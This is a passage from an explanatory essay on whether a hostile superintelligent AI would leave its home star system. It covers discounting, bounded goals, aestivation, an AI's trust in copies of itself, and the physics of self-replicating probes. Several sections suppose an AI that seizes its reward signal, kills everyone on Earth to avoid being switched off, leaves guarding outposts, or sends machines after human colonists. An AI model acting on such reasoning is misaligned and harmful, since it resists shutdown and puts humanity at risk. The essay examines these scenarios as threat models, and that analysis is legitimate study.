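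Cannell's second argument is that the AI could make better use of its resources at home. People could mount an expedition to a nearby star today, he writes, but they would get a much better return by investing the same resources in computer chips. Each improvement in chips makes staying at home more attractive. In reply to readers, he said that this was his real argument and that impatience had little to do with it. He asked why nobody had colonised Antarctica if expansion was so worthwhile.

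This works as long as there is room to grow at home. *The future of growth*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, quotes a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson suggesting that the room would run out quickly. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and the solar system contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms. At that rate, in about 2,300 years every atom would have to support an economy as large as one average person's income today. An AI whose economy doubled every month would reach that point in 13 years. Cannell thinks that unknown physics or new kinds of computing might raise the limits. But unless the limits vanish altogether, investing at home only postpones expansion, and a delay of decades or centuries would lose the AI only a tiny share of the galaxies it could reach.

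### Colder places and later times

If an AI cares mostly about computing, it also has reason to care about temperature. Erasing one bit of information uses at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer sheds its heat, in degrees above absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This is Landauer's limit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, a joule can erase a hundred times as many bits as it can at room temperature.

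In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to leave home and migrate towards the galaxy's rim, stopping where matter becomes too thin. Starlight slightly warms everything in the galaxy, but it is fainter towards the edge, so each joule allows more computing there. In the outermost regions, the computing possible per joule grows with the square root of the distance from the galactic centre, so a civilisation four times as far out gets twice as much. The civilisations would travel slowly, as compact stores of information, and stay together, because scattering pieces across the galaxy would again delay communication between the pieces.

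The same concern for efficiency that is supposed to keep an AI at home would also move it tens of thousands of light-years to somewhere colder, which complicates the case for staying. But most of the benefit is available much closer. Sunlight warms a dark object at Earth's distance to about 280 degrees above absolute zero. At a hundred times that distance, about three times as far out as Neptune, it warms the object to only about 28 degrees, so a joule there can do ten times as much computation. Even empty space between galaxies, at 2.7 degrees, would offer only another factor of ten. An AI would have to be planning very far ahead to think the second factor worth the journey.

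A migrating civilisation might benefit colonists by leaving its old region to them. Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that such a civilisation would ever find it worthwhile to police the galaxy, although they mean guarding against supernovae and similar disasters rather than against people.

An AI could also wait for the universe to cool, an idea Sandberg and colleagues call the aestivation hypothesis (to aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer). Space is filled with radiation left over from the early universe, which is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. By Landauer's limit, a joule could then power about 10³⁰ times as much computing as it can today.

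If that is right, waiting is worth far more than expanding. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy in that distant future, would power more computing than burning the entire observable universe now. They remark in a footnote that "stay at home" civilisations with goals they can eventually satisfy might therefore be common. An AI that wanted a huge but finite amount of computing could conserve the Earth's resources until then.

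They think this would be risky, though, because less patient civilisations might arrive in the meantime, so the civilisations in their hypothesis secure a large region before they sleep. Wiblin and Harris (2018) suggest in the introduction to *Where are the aliens?*, an interview with Sandberg, that the sleepers could leave outposts everywhere to guard their property. Humanity might not notice the outposts until it broke the sleepers' rules, and could then be destroyed. So an AI that sleeps at home is no threat to a colony, but one that expands before it sleeps could be a serious threat.

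The physical argument for waiting also seems to be wrong. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that a computer can shed waste heat only into the background radiation, although the universe today has many other places to put it.

Suppose an AI has a hot store of matter and a cold one. Heat flowing from the hot store to the cold one powers an engine that erases bits, and the bits' disorder ends up in the cold store. This can continue until both stores reach the same temperature. The number of bits the AI can erase depends on how different the stores were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. So if the process is perfectly efficient, the AI loses nothing by starting today.

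Waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. All its matter is then at the same temperature, and only the sky is colder. Even then, it could build an insulated box from otherwise useless matter, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use the box as a new store while the sky outside went on cooling. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to seize as much of it as possible.

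They warn that their model is crude and might not hold up under a realistic treatment of cosmology. But Sandberg agreed that they had summarised his argument fairly, and in April 2019 Wiblin and Harris added a note to their interview that the new paper strongly disputed the theory. The aestivation hypothesis is now a poor reason to expect an AI to stay in its home system.

### Goals that an AI can satisfy

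None of these theories gives a reason to stay that would apply to every AI. Whether a particular AI stays depends on its goal. It might stay if limited resources are enough to fully achieve the goal, if it values results less the later they come, or if the goal concerns only the home system.

A goal is bounded if more success counts for nothing beyond some point, as when an AI wants exactly ten paperclips. Bostrom argues that such an AI might not stop after making them, an argument that resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the red car. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that the AI would never be quite certain there were ten, so by its own standards checking again would always be better than doing nothing. It might turn whole planets into computers and instruments for counting, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.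 He adds that an AI that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the universe to defend that region and plan how to use it. Since probes need few resources, even a tiny benefit might justify sending them.

An AI with a bounded goal can gain only so much from expanding, so even a small risk could outweigh the benefit. If it is already 99.9999% sure of success, then even a billion galaxies could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If sending out probes carried a two-in-a-million chance of making it fail, perhaps by attracting a hostile civilisation, the AI would do better to stay at home. An AI with an open-ended goal would accept a far greater risk, because a second star would double what it had.

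Checking and defence also call for different amounts of expansion. The power of a second star wouldn't make a count of ten paperclips much more reliable. Any doubts left after a trillion recounts would be ones that recounting can't remove, such as whether the AI has a flawed idea of what a paperclip is. Defence is a better reason to travel, because some dangers come from outside the home system and the AI can't deal with all of them from there. Bostrom's reply is therefore fairly persuasive on defence and much less so on checking. This suggests that the AI would watch its surroundings and go after particular threats, which could include human colonies, but would have little reason to expand into distant galaxies that contain no threat.

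A deadline weakens the reply further. If the goal is to have ten paperclips by noon, nothing the AI does after noon can make any difference, so it has no reason to keep checking. A repeating goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, also discourages endless checking, because turning the planet into checking equipment might disrupt next year's production, which is a bigger risk than a miscount. But an AI told to make ten paperclips as soon as possible, with no deadline, could go on checking forever after it had finished.

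### Impatience

An AI might also care less about benefits the longer it has to wait for them, which economists call discounting. This would do little to keep it at home, even though other stars are years or centuries away, because a star yields far more energy than sending a probe uses.

Suppose the AI discounts future energy at a rate *r*, so that a joule arriving after *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) of a joule today. Suppose also that it is considering sending a 5 kg probe, including antimatter for braking, to a Sun-like star at 0.99*c*. Making the antimatter and accelerating the probe would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ joules with no losses. Humanity currently uses that much energy in about two days, while the Sun, which emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, produces it in about eight billionths of a second.

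If the probe builds a Dyson swarm, the AI gains the star's whole output, *P*, which is about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. An income of *P* that continues indefinitely is worth *P*/*r* when it starts. The probe is worth sending if this value, discounted over the length of the flight, is greater than its cost, *C*. The longest flight worth making therefore lasts

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*P*/(*rC*)) years.

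At a discount rate of 1% a year, the star is worth nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ times the resources used for the probe when the swarm starts work. Discounting takes about 4,050 years to cancel that advantage, so the probe is worth sending to stars up to about 4,000 light-years away.

| Discount rate per year | Time for a joule to lose half its value | Most distant star worth a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 42,000 light-years |
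| 1% | 69 years | 4,000 light-years |
| 10% | 7 years | 380 light-years |
| 69% | 1 year | 52 light-years |
| 790% | 32 days | 4.2 light-years (Proxima) |

Even with a discount rate of 10% a year, which is high enough that most human infrastructure would not seem worth its cost, the AI would want every star within 380 light-years, of which there are hundreds of thousands. It would leave alone Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, only if it discounted the future so steeply that a benefit lost half its value with less than a month's delay.

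These figures hardly depend on the cost of the probe. If it cost a million times as much, the limit at a 1% discount rate would fall only from 4,000 light-years to about 2,600. The figures depend more on how long the swarm takes to build, because each year of construction counts the same as a year of travel. If the swarm took 400 years to build, sending a probe would never be worthwhile at a 10% discount rate, even to Proxima, but at 1% it would still be worthwhile out to about 3,600 light-years.

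Cannell's argument about investing at home fits into the same calculation. If the AI's economy doubled every year, using a joule on a probe would mean giving up that growth, which has the same effect as a discount rate of 69%. Probes would still be worth sending up to 52 light-years, and much farther once growth slowed.

The table's limits also apply only to a single flight. Bostrom has pointed out that an AI that discounts the future discounts the resources it will spend then, too. Suppose a probe reaches a star and its descendants launch another probe from there a thousand years from now. Seen from home today, the resources that launch uses and the energy it brings in shrink by the same factor, so if one hop is worthwhile, the next is too. A moderately impatient AI would spread in shorter hops, but it wouldn't stop at 380 or 4,000 light-years.

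An AI would stay in its home system if it discounted the future by subjective time. If it thought a million times as fast as a person and discounted by 1% per subjective year, every 36 minutes of delay would halve a reward's value to it. It would never send anything to Proxima, but it also wouldn't build a Dyson swarm or wait for a rocket to reach Mars. It is hard to imagine it carrying out a plan to destroy humanity that took even a week. One reader of Cannell's post argued that discounting should depend on how long a machine expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, rather than on how fast it thinks. Cannell largely agreed.

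There is also reason to expect low discount rates. People discount future benefits partly because they might not live to enjoy them, and Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation that has removed most of the dangers it faces has less reason to discount. A hostile AI that had eliminated its only rivals might be in that position.

### Goals that concern only the home system

An AI might not care what happens outside its home system. If it wants paperclips on Earth, a paperclip at Proxima is worth nothing to it. This is a much stronger reason to stay than discounting future rewards, which makes the reward for expanding smaller but doesn't remove it.

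The AI might still want to bring energy or matter home, as Ćirković's city-state does. If it could beam a distant star's output back without loss, it would have to wait for the probe to arrive and then for the beam to return, so each limit in the table would roughly halve. At a discount rate of 10%, stars within about 190 light-years would still be worth a probe. Shipping matter is less attractive. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, while accelerating a cargo of hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes 0.5% and stopping it takes about as much. An AI that relied on fusion would therefore lose energy on a shipment at that speed. At a twentieth of the speed of light, the journey would use up a little over a third of the energy in the cargo, but a shipment from Proxima would take about 85 years.

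A very patient AI could gather more matter by bringing it home from elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation that could turn any kind of matter into energy and travel outward at nearly the speed of light could bring back about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster before cosmic expansion made the rest unreachable. Transport would use up more than nine-tenths of the reachable mass. So an AI whose goal applies only at home would stay there if the Sun supplied enough for its purposes, or if it were too impatient to wait for deliveries. It would have reason to expand if it wanted as much matter as possible at home and didn't mind when it arrived.

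Goals that are both local and bounded might not be rare. Training rewards an AI through signals on particular computers, and an AI could come to value the signal itself. *Superintelligence 12* describes how such an AI might seize control of the signal and hold it at its highest value, which is known as wireheading. It could kill everyone on Earth to prevent people from switching it off. After that it would need some electricity, spare parts and protection for a few machines, which the solar system could supply for billions of years. It would have no use for a planet at another star, and a colony there would matter to it only if the colonists might one day come back.

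## Whether an AI could trust copies of itself light-years away

Because messages between stars take years, any machines that an AI sends to another star must make many decisions alone, and they might eventually act against the AI that sent them. If the AI feared this enough, it might not expand, even though expanding would otherwise serve its goal.

### The control argument

A user of Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a website where people work out the details of fictional worlds, set out this idea in a question titled *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*. The user imagines a superintelligence, the Ruler, that has taken control of its civilisation. To run distant operations, it needs helpers that can act independently, and they need more independence as the operations get larger and farther away. The Ruler could make its helpers less intelligent than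 itself. But it would know that beings of human intelligence can build a superintelligence, and a helper able to manage a solar system might do the same.

The Ruler also couldn't be sure what its helpers were doing. The post grants that encryption might stop anyone from altering messages on the way, but an enemy could still jam them or force a helper to send false ones. The most important messages would be about wars and meetings with new species, and interference is likely at just those times. A helper cut off from home would have to decide for itself. Expansion would therefore risk "ruining everything while achieving close to nothing in the short term". The Ruler would instead keep to the region it could supervise directly, perhaps only part of the solar system.

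The post allows that an AI might value its final goal more than power and security. An AI with wholly unselfish goals might also release copies of itself, but copies in different places would see different things and could still come into conflict.

Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about human governments in a blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. A world government that had controlled overpopulation, economic competition and changes in values could lose that control if it allowed independent colonies, so it might ban them. Hanson points out that one lasting failure can undo every success, and that this risk grows with more colonies, longer distances and better technology.

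The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed in 1983 that civilisations would avoid building self-copying probes because copying errors might make them dangerous, according to *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013). Others have since studied mutant probes that feed on normal ones. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models both kinds moving between stars in a network. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers how a probe recognises its own kind. If the same part of the probe's program also controls how it gathers material, one mutation could produce a predator that eats only the original type.

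According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), predator probes wouldn't stop the expansion, because the loyal probes leave home in every direction at top speed and the predators, which also have to stop and copy themselves, can't overtake them all. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that the two populations would rise and fall in cycles rather than die out. These are good reasons to think probes would keep spreading, but the AI also cares whether those probes are loyal to it. Predators that can't catch the frontier could still turn back towards the AI at home, which is easier to reach because it isn't moving away from them.

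### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose the AI is considering a single colony. Let *p* be the chance that the colony turns into a rival, *V* the value of a loyal colony, and *L* what the AI would lose to a rival. It should expand if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*,

which is the same as *p* < *V*/(*V* + *L*).

An AI with one star and an open-ended goal would double its resources by sending a copy of itself to a second star. If the copy could at worst take the first star, the AI would stand to gain as much as it could lose, and it should expand if the chance of betrayal is below one half. An AI with a bounded goal might gain at most a millionth of what it could lose, and it should then expand only if the chance of betrayal is below about one in a million.

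An AI with an open-ended goal has more to lose as it grows. Suppose each new star adds a probability *p* that the copy sent there becomes a rival and takes everything. An AI with *N* equally valuable stars should then add another only if *p* is below 1/(*N* + 1). If *p* is one in a million, it should stop at about a million stars, a tiny part of the Milky Way's 250 billion. By then it would already have run a 63% risk of losing everything, which it would accept only if it cared solely about the average outcome.

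Even if each colony had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a rival, an AI with a billion independent colonies should expect about a thousand rivals.

| Chance that a colony turns rival | Number of colonies | Expected rivals | Chance of no rivals at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
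| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to human settlers. It argues that, given enough time and perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent groups, someone will almost inevitably create a danger that could destroy a galactic civilisation.

The table assumes that colonies fail independently, but copies of one AI share a design. If the only danger were a flaw common to all of them, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that all billion colonies became rivals, and otherwise none would. The expected number of rivals would still be a thousand, but an AI that feared even one rival would much prefer these odds to those of independent failure.

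The numbers also matter much less if each rival can do only local damage. If a thousand rivals each captured a thousand neighbouring colonies, the AI would lose a million colonies out of a billion, or 0.1%. Such containment seems plausible in a settled region, where loyal colonies with the same technology would surround any rival. But a rival on an open frontier could spread as fast as the loyal probes. The AI might even lose everything if a rival built something much more intelligent than its neighbours, a concern raised in the Worldbuilding post.

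### Copying a goal without errors

The AI can do a lot to lower *p*, and copying is the easiest part to make safe. Living things evolve because some errors in copying DNA survive, but a computer can store several copies of the same data, compare them and correct the differences.

Suppose the AI's mind takes up 100 terabytes, which Armstrong and Sandberg give as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping during the journey. A single copy would arrive with about 800 billion wrong bits. If the probe instead carries 21 copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, an error survives only where at least 11 copies are wrong in the same place, which has a chance of about 3.5 in 10²⁸ for each bit. Armstrong and Sandberg's largest plan sends 40 probes to each of about four billion galaxies, and the chance of even one wrong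 bit across all those probes would be less than 5%. At the storage density of DNA, the 21 copies together would weigh about a fiftieth of a milligram.

A probe can repeat the vote before it copies itself, so errors needn't build up from one generation to the next. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* likewise argues that protecting the probes' instructions keeps errors from accumulating, and calls this protection essential for preventing an arms race between predators and prey.

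This reply assumes that errors strike each copy separately, but a fault in the program that counts the votes could corrupt every copy. It also assumes that preserving the data preserves the goal, which would be true if the AI kept its goal in a separate file that nothing else could change. In today's neural networks, though, whatever serves as a goal is mixed up with skills and knowledge, so a copy's goal might change when it learned something new. The AI could forbid its copies to learn, but then they might fail at the first unfamiliar problem. It could also station several copies at each star to check one another. They would notice if one copy's goal changed, but perhaps not if the same experience had changed them all.

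Even a perfect copy can be a rival if the goal refers to the AI itself. An AI that wants to keep its own reward signal high would produce a copy that wants to keep the copy's signal high instead. Their programs would be identical, but the copy would have no reason to send energy home or protect the original. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere would value a copy's paperclips as much as its own. So the goals that give an AI the strongest reason to expand are also among those that make its copies easiest to trust.

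### The AI's own alignment problem

A colony might not remain a copy for long, since it could redesign itself or build a more capable successor. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI has reason to fear such improvements, because a more capable AI would threaten its maker for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. He adds that the maker might not be able to correct a successor whose values had drifted, because the successor would want to keep its new values. His argument applies only to an AI that can improve itself, understands the danger and doesn't know how to align the result.

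This caution partly answers the fear that distant helpers will build something stronger. A loyal copy would share the original's goal, and so would have the same reasons not to create a successor it couldn't trust. It would create one only if it had already become disloyal, was careless, or was desperate enough to take the risk, as a colony under attack and cut off from home might be.

Whether an AI could trust its copies depends largely on how it became superintelligent. If it redesigned itself many times and kept its goal throughout, it has already solved most of the problem. If people trained it to that level, it might understand its own workings little better than they did. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another forum post, suggests that each AI could build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, perhaps inventing better alignment methods along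 the way. But if each step had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps.

An AI that hadn't solved the problem could wait a thousand years, losing almost nothing, and spend that time testing copies within its home system. Unless the problem has no solution, the control argument is a better reason for an AI to delay expansion than to give it up. The delay could still matter a great deal to people on a colony ship, since it would give them a thousand-year head start.

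The AI could instead send machines too simple to rebel. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn contains everything needed to build "a giant factory to produce more acorns", and it does this without any intelligence. Such a probe could build solar collectors and then wait for coded orders from home. If it shut down whenever the orders stopped, it would be hard to turn against its maker, but anyone who could jam the signal could disable it. A simple machine might also struggle against intelligent opponents. But a weapon that destroys itself along with its target has to stay loyal only until it strikes, so the problem of control is a much weaker reason to doubt a single attack than to doubt permanent settlement.

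### Few generations or many

Even if each copy is very reliable, a long chain of copies gives values more chances to change. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes what could happen over such a chain. Colonists settle a star, build up resources and send "seeds" to other stars, where the process repeats. A colony with resources *R* can launch *R*/*C* seeds if each one costs *C*. If it has to launch *A* seeds for one to survive the trip, the number that arrive is

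*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

If *G* were greater than 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could launch sooner or aim farther, accept that fewer seeds would arrive, and still pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. This would continue until *G* fell to 1. At that point, only one seed from each star would found a new colony on average, and colonists would have used the rest of their resources to expand faster.

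Selection could favor faster copies without anyone planning it. If one copy of the AI came to care slightly more about speed and slightly less about paperclips, its descendants would reach new stars first, and over many generations the frontier would fill with machines that cared about little except getting ahead. Hanson's result assumes that colonies are free to act on their own values, that those values vary or can change, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to work. Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly the colonists' ancestors coordinated during a crucial period. A single AI that copied one goal exactly would start with nearly the most coordination possible.

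Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's model depends on short hops. If the AI launches probes from one place directly at very many destinations, which is called high fan-out, two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. Suppose the goal has a one-in-a-million chance of changing each time the AI is copied. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, after which about one colony in a hundred would have a changed goal. After two generations, only two in a million would, and selection would have had almost no time to favour them. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that one civilisation could plausibly keep the same motives in all its colonies.

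However, the AI might not choose such a route. *Space races*, a later paper from the same Oxford institute, concedes that the long-range plan isn't designed for speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to other strategies. *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that launching everything from one solar system is also less efficient than an alternative more like Hanson's. An AI that worried about loyalty might accept being somewhat slower or less efficient to keep the chain short. Even then, about 2,000 of its billion colonies would have changed goals.

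Counting generations also misses changes within a generation. A colony of very fast minds could change its goals within a year without making a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes can lie inert during the flight, but some of the machines that run a star for the next billion years must stay active. Their reply therefore works best for colonies that do the same simple job forever.

### Rivals the AI did not create

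Staying at home protects an AI only from its own copies. Aliens or escaped humans could still build something that threatened it, and a distant colony might warn the AI or survive as a backup. If *s* is the amount by which a colony lowers the AI's chance of losing to outsiders, and *H* is what it would lose to them, then it should expand if

(1 − *p*)*V* + *sH* > *pL*.

Suppose the AI has no use for another star (*V* = 0) and either kind of rival would take everything (*H* = *L*). The AI should then send a colony whenever the colony is more likely to save it than to betray it (*s* > *p*). This assumes that outside rivals are a real danger and that a colony would help against them.

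In his blog post, Hanson accepts that a civilisation that banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it met one that hadn't. But he expects this to happen in roughly a billion years, and doubts that rulers would give it much weight against more immediate concerns. An AI worried only about aliens could likewise spend a very long time making its copies trustworthy. Humans who had already left would be a more urgent problem, because they might build a rival within decades or centuries. An AI that took that threat seriously might have to send machines after them before it was sure it could trust the machines.

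## How fast self-copying probes could travel

The fastest machine built so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, passed the Sun at about 192 km per second, or 0.06% of the speed of light. Claims that an AI's probes would go hundreds of times faster rest on calculation. The most detailed calculation is still *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg work out what it would take to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy. They allow any technique that known physics permits and that future engineers could plausibly master. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task that anyone can perform. In a talk on the same work, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong calls such an expansion "easy" but stresses that the word belongs in quotation marks.

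### A 30-gram seed and a dismantled planet

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus everything it needs for the journey. Replicator designs vary enormously in weight. Robert Freitas's 1980 design weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself, while a later theoretical design for a molecular assembler weighs less than a bacterium. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, including the AI and its manipulator arms, partly because a one-gram acorn already does something similar. The weight of the rest of the probe scales with the replicator's, so a 500-tonne replicator would make each probe about 17 million times heavier.

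Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that a 30-gram machine could do so may therefore be less certain than the assumptions they consider weakest, about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust in the way.

The energy for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. Half of the rock is suitable for solar collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. At these rates, one square kilometre of collector lifts enough rock in five years to make nearly 700 more, and about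 six such rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, the swarm takes 31 years and 85 days to build, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years.

The swarm would grow so fast that the details matter less than one might expect. If the collectors took 50 years to make instead of five, the swarm would still be complete in two or three centuries. But the 31-year estimate starts with the first square kilometre of panels already built. If those panels weighed a thousand tonnes, a 30-gram replicator would have to double its mass about 25 times to make them. That would add about two years if each doubling took a month, and 25 years if each took a year.

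Fixed launchers then accelerate the probes. These could be coilguns, which use magnetic fields to push an object along a track, or lasers or particle beams. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy ends up in the probe, but they don't say how long the track would be. At 40,000 times Earth's gravitational acceleration, a probe would need 35 million km of track to reach 0.5*c* and 1.4 billion km, about the distance from the Sun to Saturn, to reach 0.99*c*. A laser needs no track, but it has to stay focused on the probe over the same distance.

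### Stopping at the other end

A probe can't copy itself at a star that it flies past at half the speed of light. Since nobody is waiting at the destination to slow it down, Armstrong and Sandberg give it a rocket. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed to the fuel:

Δ*v* = *c* tanh(*w* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)).

Here *m*₀ is the probe's mass before it brakes, *m*₁ is the mass left when it has stopped, and *w* is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of *c*. The function tanh gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, so no amount of fuel can change a rocket's speed by as much as *c*. The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the reaction turns into energy:

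*w* = √(2η − η²).

Armstrong and Sandberg take η to be 0.185 for antimatter, because a rocket can't direct all of the energy from annihilation backwards. The figure is 0.00375 for fusing deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, and about 0.0008 for splitting uranium-235. After they allow for the weight of the engine, *w* is 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. To stop a 30-gram replicator, the probe would need the following mass before braking.

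| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 79 g | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8*c* | 208 g | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99*c* | 3.2 kg | 1.28 billion tonnes | 1.5 times the mass of Jupiter |

Raising the speed from 0.8*c* to 0.99*c* makes the fusion rocket impractical. Rearranging the equation gives *m*₀/*m*₁ = exp[artanh(Δ*v*/*c*)/*w*], where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Between those two speeds, artanh(Δ*v*/*c*) rises from 1.10 to 2.65. Dividing by fusion's small *w* gives exponents of 13 and 31, so the probe's mass rises from 14 tonnes to about 1.3 billion tonnes. Launching one such probe would take the Sun's whole output for half an hour.

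By the same arithmetic, a fission rocket that had to reach 0.5*c* and then stop would weigh 32 million tonnes at the start, compared with 31 tonnes if it only had to stop. The probe should therefore use its rocket only to slow down.

Armstrong and Sandberg round the workable masses up and send two fission or fusion probes, or 40 antimatter probes, to every galaxy within reach.

| Rocket | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies reached | Energy for all launches | Time to collect it |
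|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power. Because coasting probes slow down as the universe expands, one launched at 0.5*c* can travel at most 4 billion light-years, compared with 13.3 billion at 0.99*c*. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would use between about 900 and 11,000 years of the swarm's power output, still a very short time by cosmic standards.

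### How good the rockets have to be

A probe's launch mass depends exponentially on its fuel's efficiency, so a modest shortfall makes the probe much heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission rocket extracts 90% of the theoretically available energy, and note that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. A fusion probe that extracted half of the theoretical energy would weigh about 3,000 tonnes instead of 14. The same shortfall would affect an antimatter probe less, increasing its mass from 3.2 kg to 19 kg.

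Fission is also a problem for small probes because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium-235, from under a kilogram dissolved in water to about 50 kg as a bare metal sphere. The engine would therefore stop long before the probe's mass fell to 30 grams. If it stopped with 3 kg left, the probe's starting mass would have to be a hundred times greater, about 3,100 tonnes.

Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe uses tritium as fuel, but half of any store of tritium decays in about 12 years, so a probe bound for another galaxy would have none left when it arrived. The probe could use helium-3 instead, which doesn't decay and gives about as much energy per kilogram when it fuses with deuterium, though that reaction is harder to start.

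Antimatter fuel would last forever if nothing touched it, but the probe would have to keep kilograms of it away from ordinary matter for what could be billions of years. Particle accelerators have so far made well under a millionth of a gram. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that making antimatter wastes no energy. If only a billionth of the energy became antimatter, the swarm would need about 19,000 years to make fuel for the whole fleet, but only a few seconds to make fuel for one probe.

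### Other ways to stop

A probe that could brake without a rocket would avoid these problems. The leading candidate is a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) calls the requirements "daunting", since the loop must carry about a million amperes and the gas often has less than one particle per cubic centimetre. The sail's braking force also weakens as the probe slows. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) finds that a magnetic sail alone takes a long time to slow a probe to the speeds at which planets orbit, and studies pairing it with an electrically charged sail. A small rocket could also do the final braking, because slowing down from low speeds takes little fuel.

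Armstrong and Sandberg leave out magnetic sails to keep their design conservative. They also consider sending 1 kg probes with almost no fuel to the most distant galaxies, relying on cosmic expansion for most of the braking. This would suit only an AI willing to wait a very long time, because a probe brought completely to rest by expansion would take infinitely long to arrive.

Once the first probe had arrived and built an industry, it could shine lasers on later probes to slow them down. The fast rockets might therefore matter only for the first visit to each place.

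### Dust between the galaxies

At 0.99*c*, a dust grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across hits a probe with 800,000 joules of energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg compare to a grenade. They assume that the probe can survive weaker impacts and repair itself.

Let ρ be the number of more dangerous grains in each cubic centimetre of space. A probe with frontal area *A* that travels a distance *d* will meet *dAρ* of them on average. If they are scattered at random, the chance of meeting none is exp(−*dAρ*), so the number of probes an AI must launch for one to arrive is

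*R* = exp(*dAρ*).

The farthest target is 4.09 billion parsecs away, or about 1.26 × 10²⁸ cm. Armstrong and Sandberg take a probe's cross-section, *A*, to be 1 cm² and estimate the density of particles large enough to destroy it, ρ, at 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ per cm³. Multiplying these three figures shows that a probe would hit about 3.5 such particles on average, so roughly one probe in 30 gets through. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that *R*, the number of probes launched for each one expected to arrive, is 30.7, which they round up to 40.

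If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, *R* would be 30.7 raised to the tenth power, or nearly 10¹⁵ probes for a single distant galaxy. A probe with ten times the frontal area would face the same odds at the original dust density. Armstrong and Sandberg say that this much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda.

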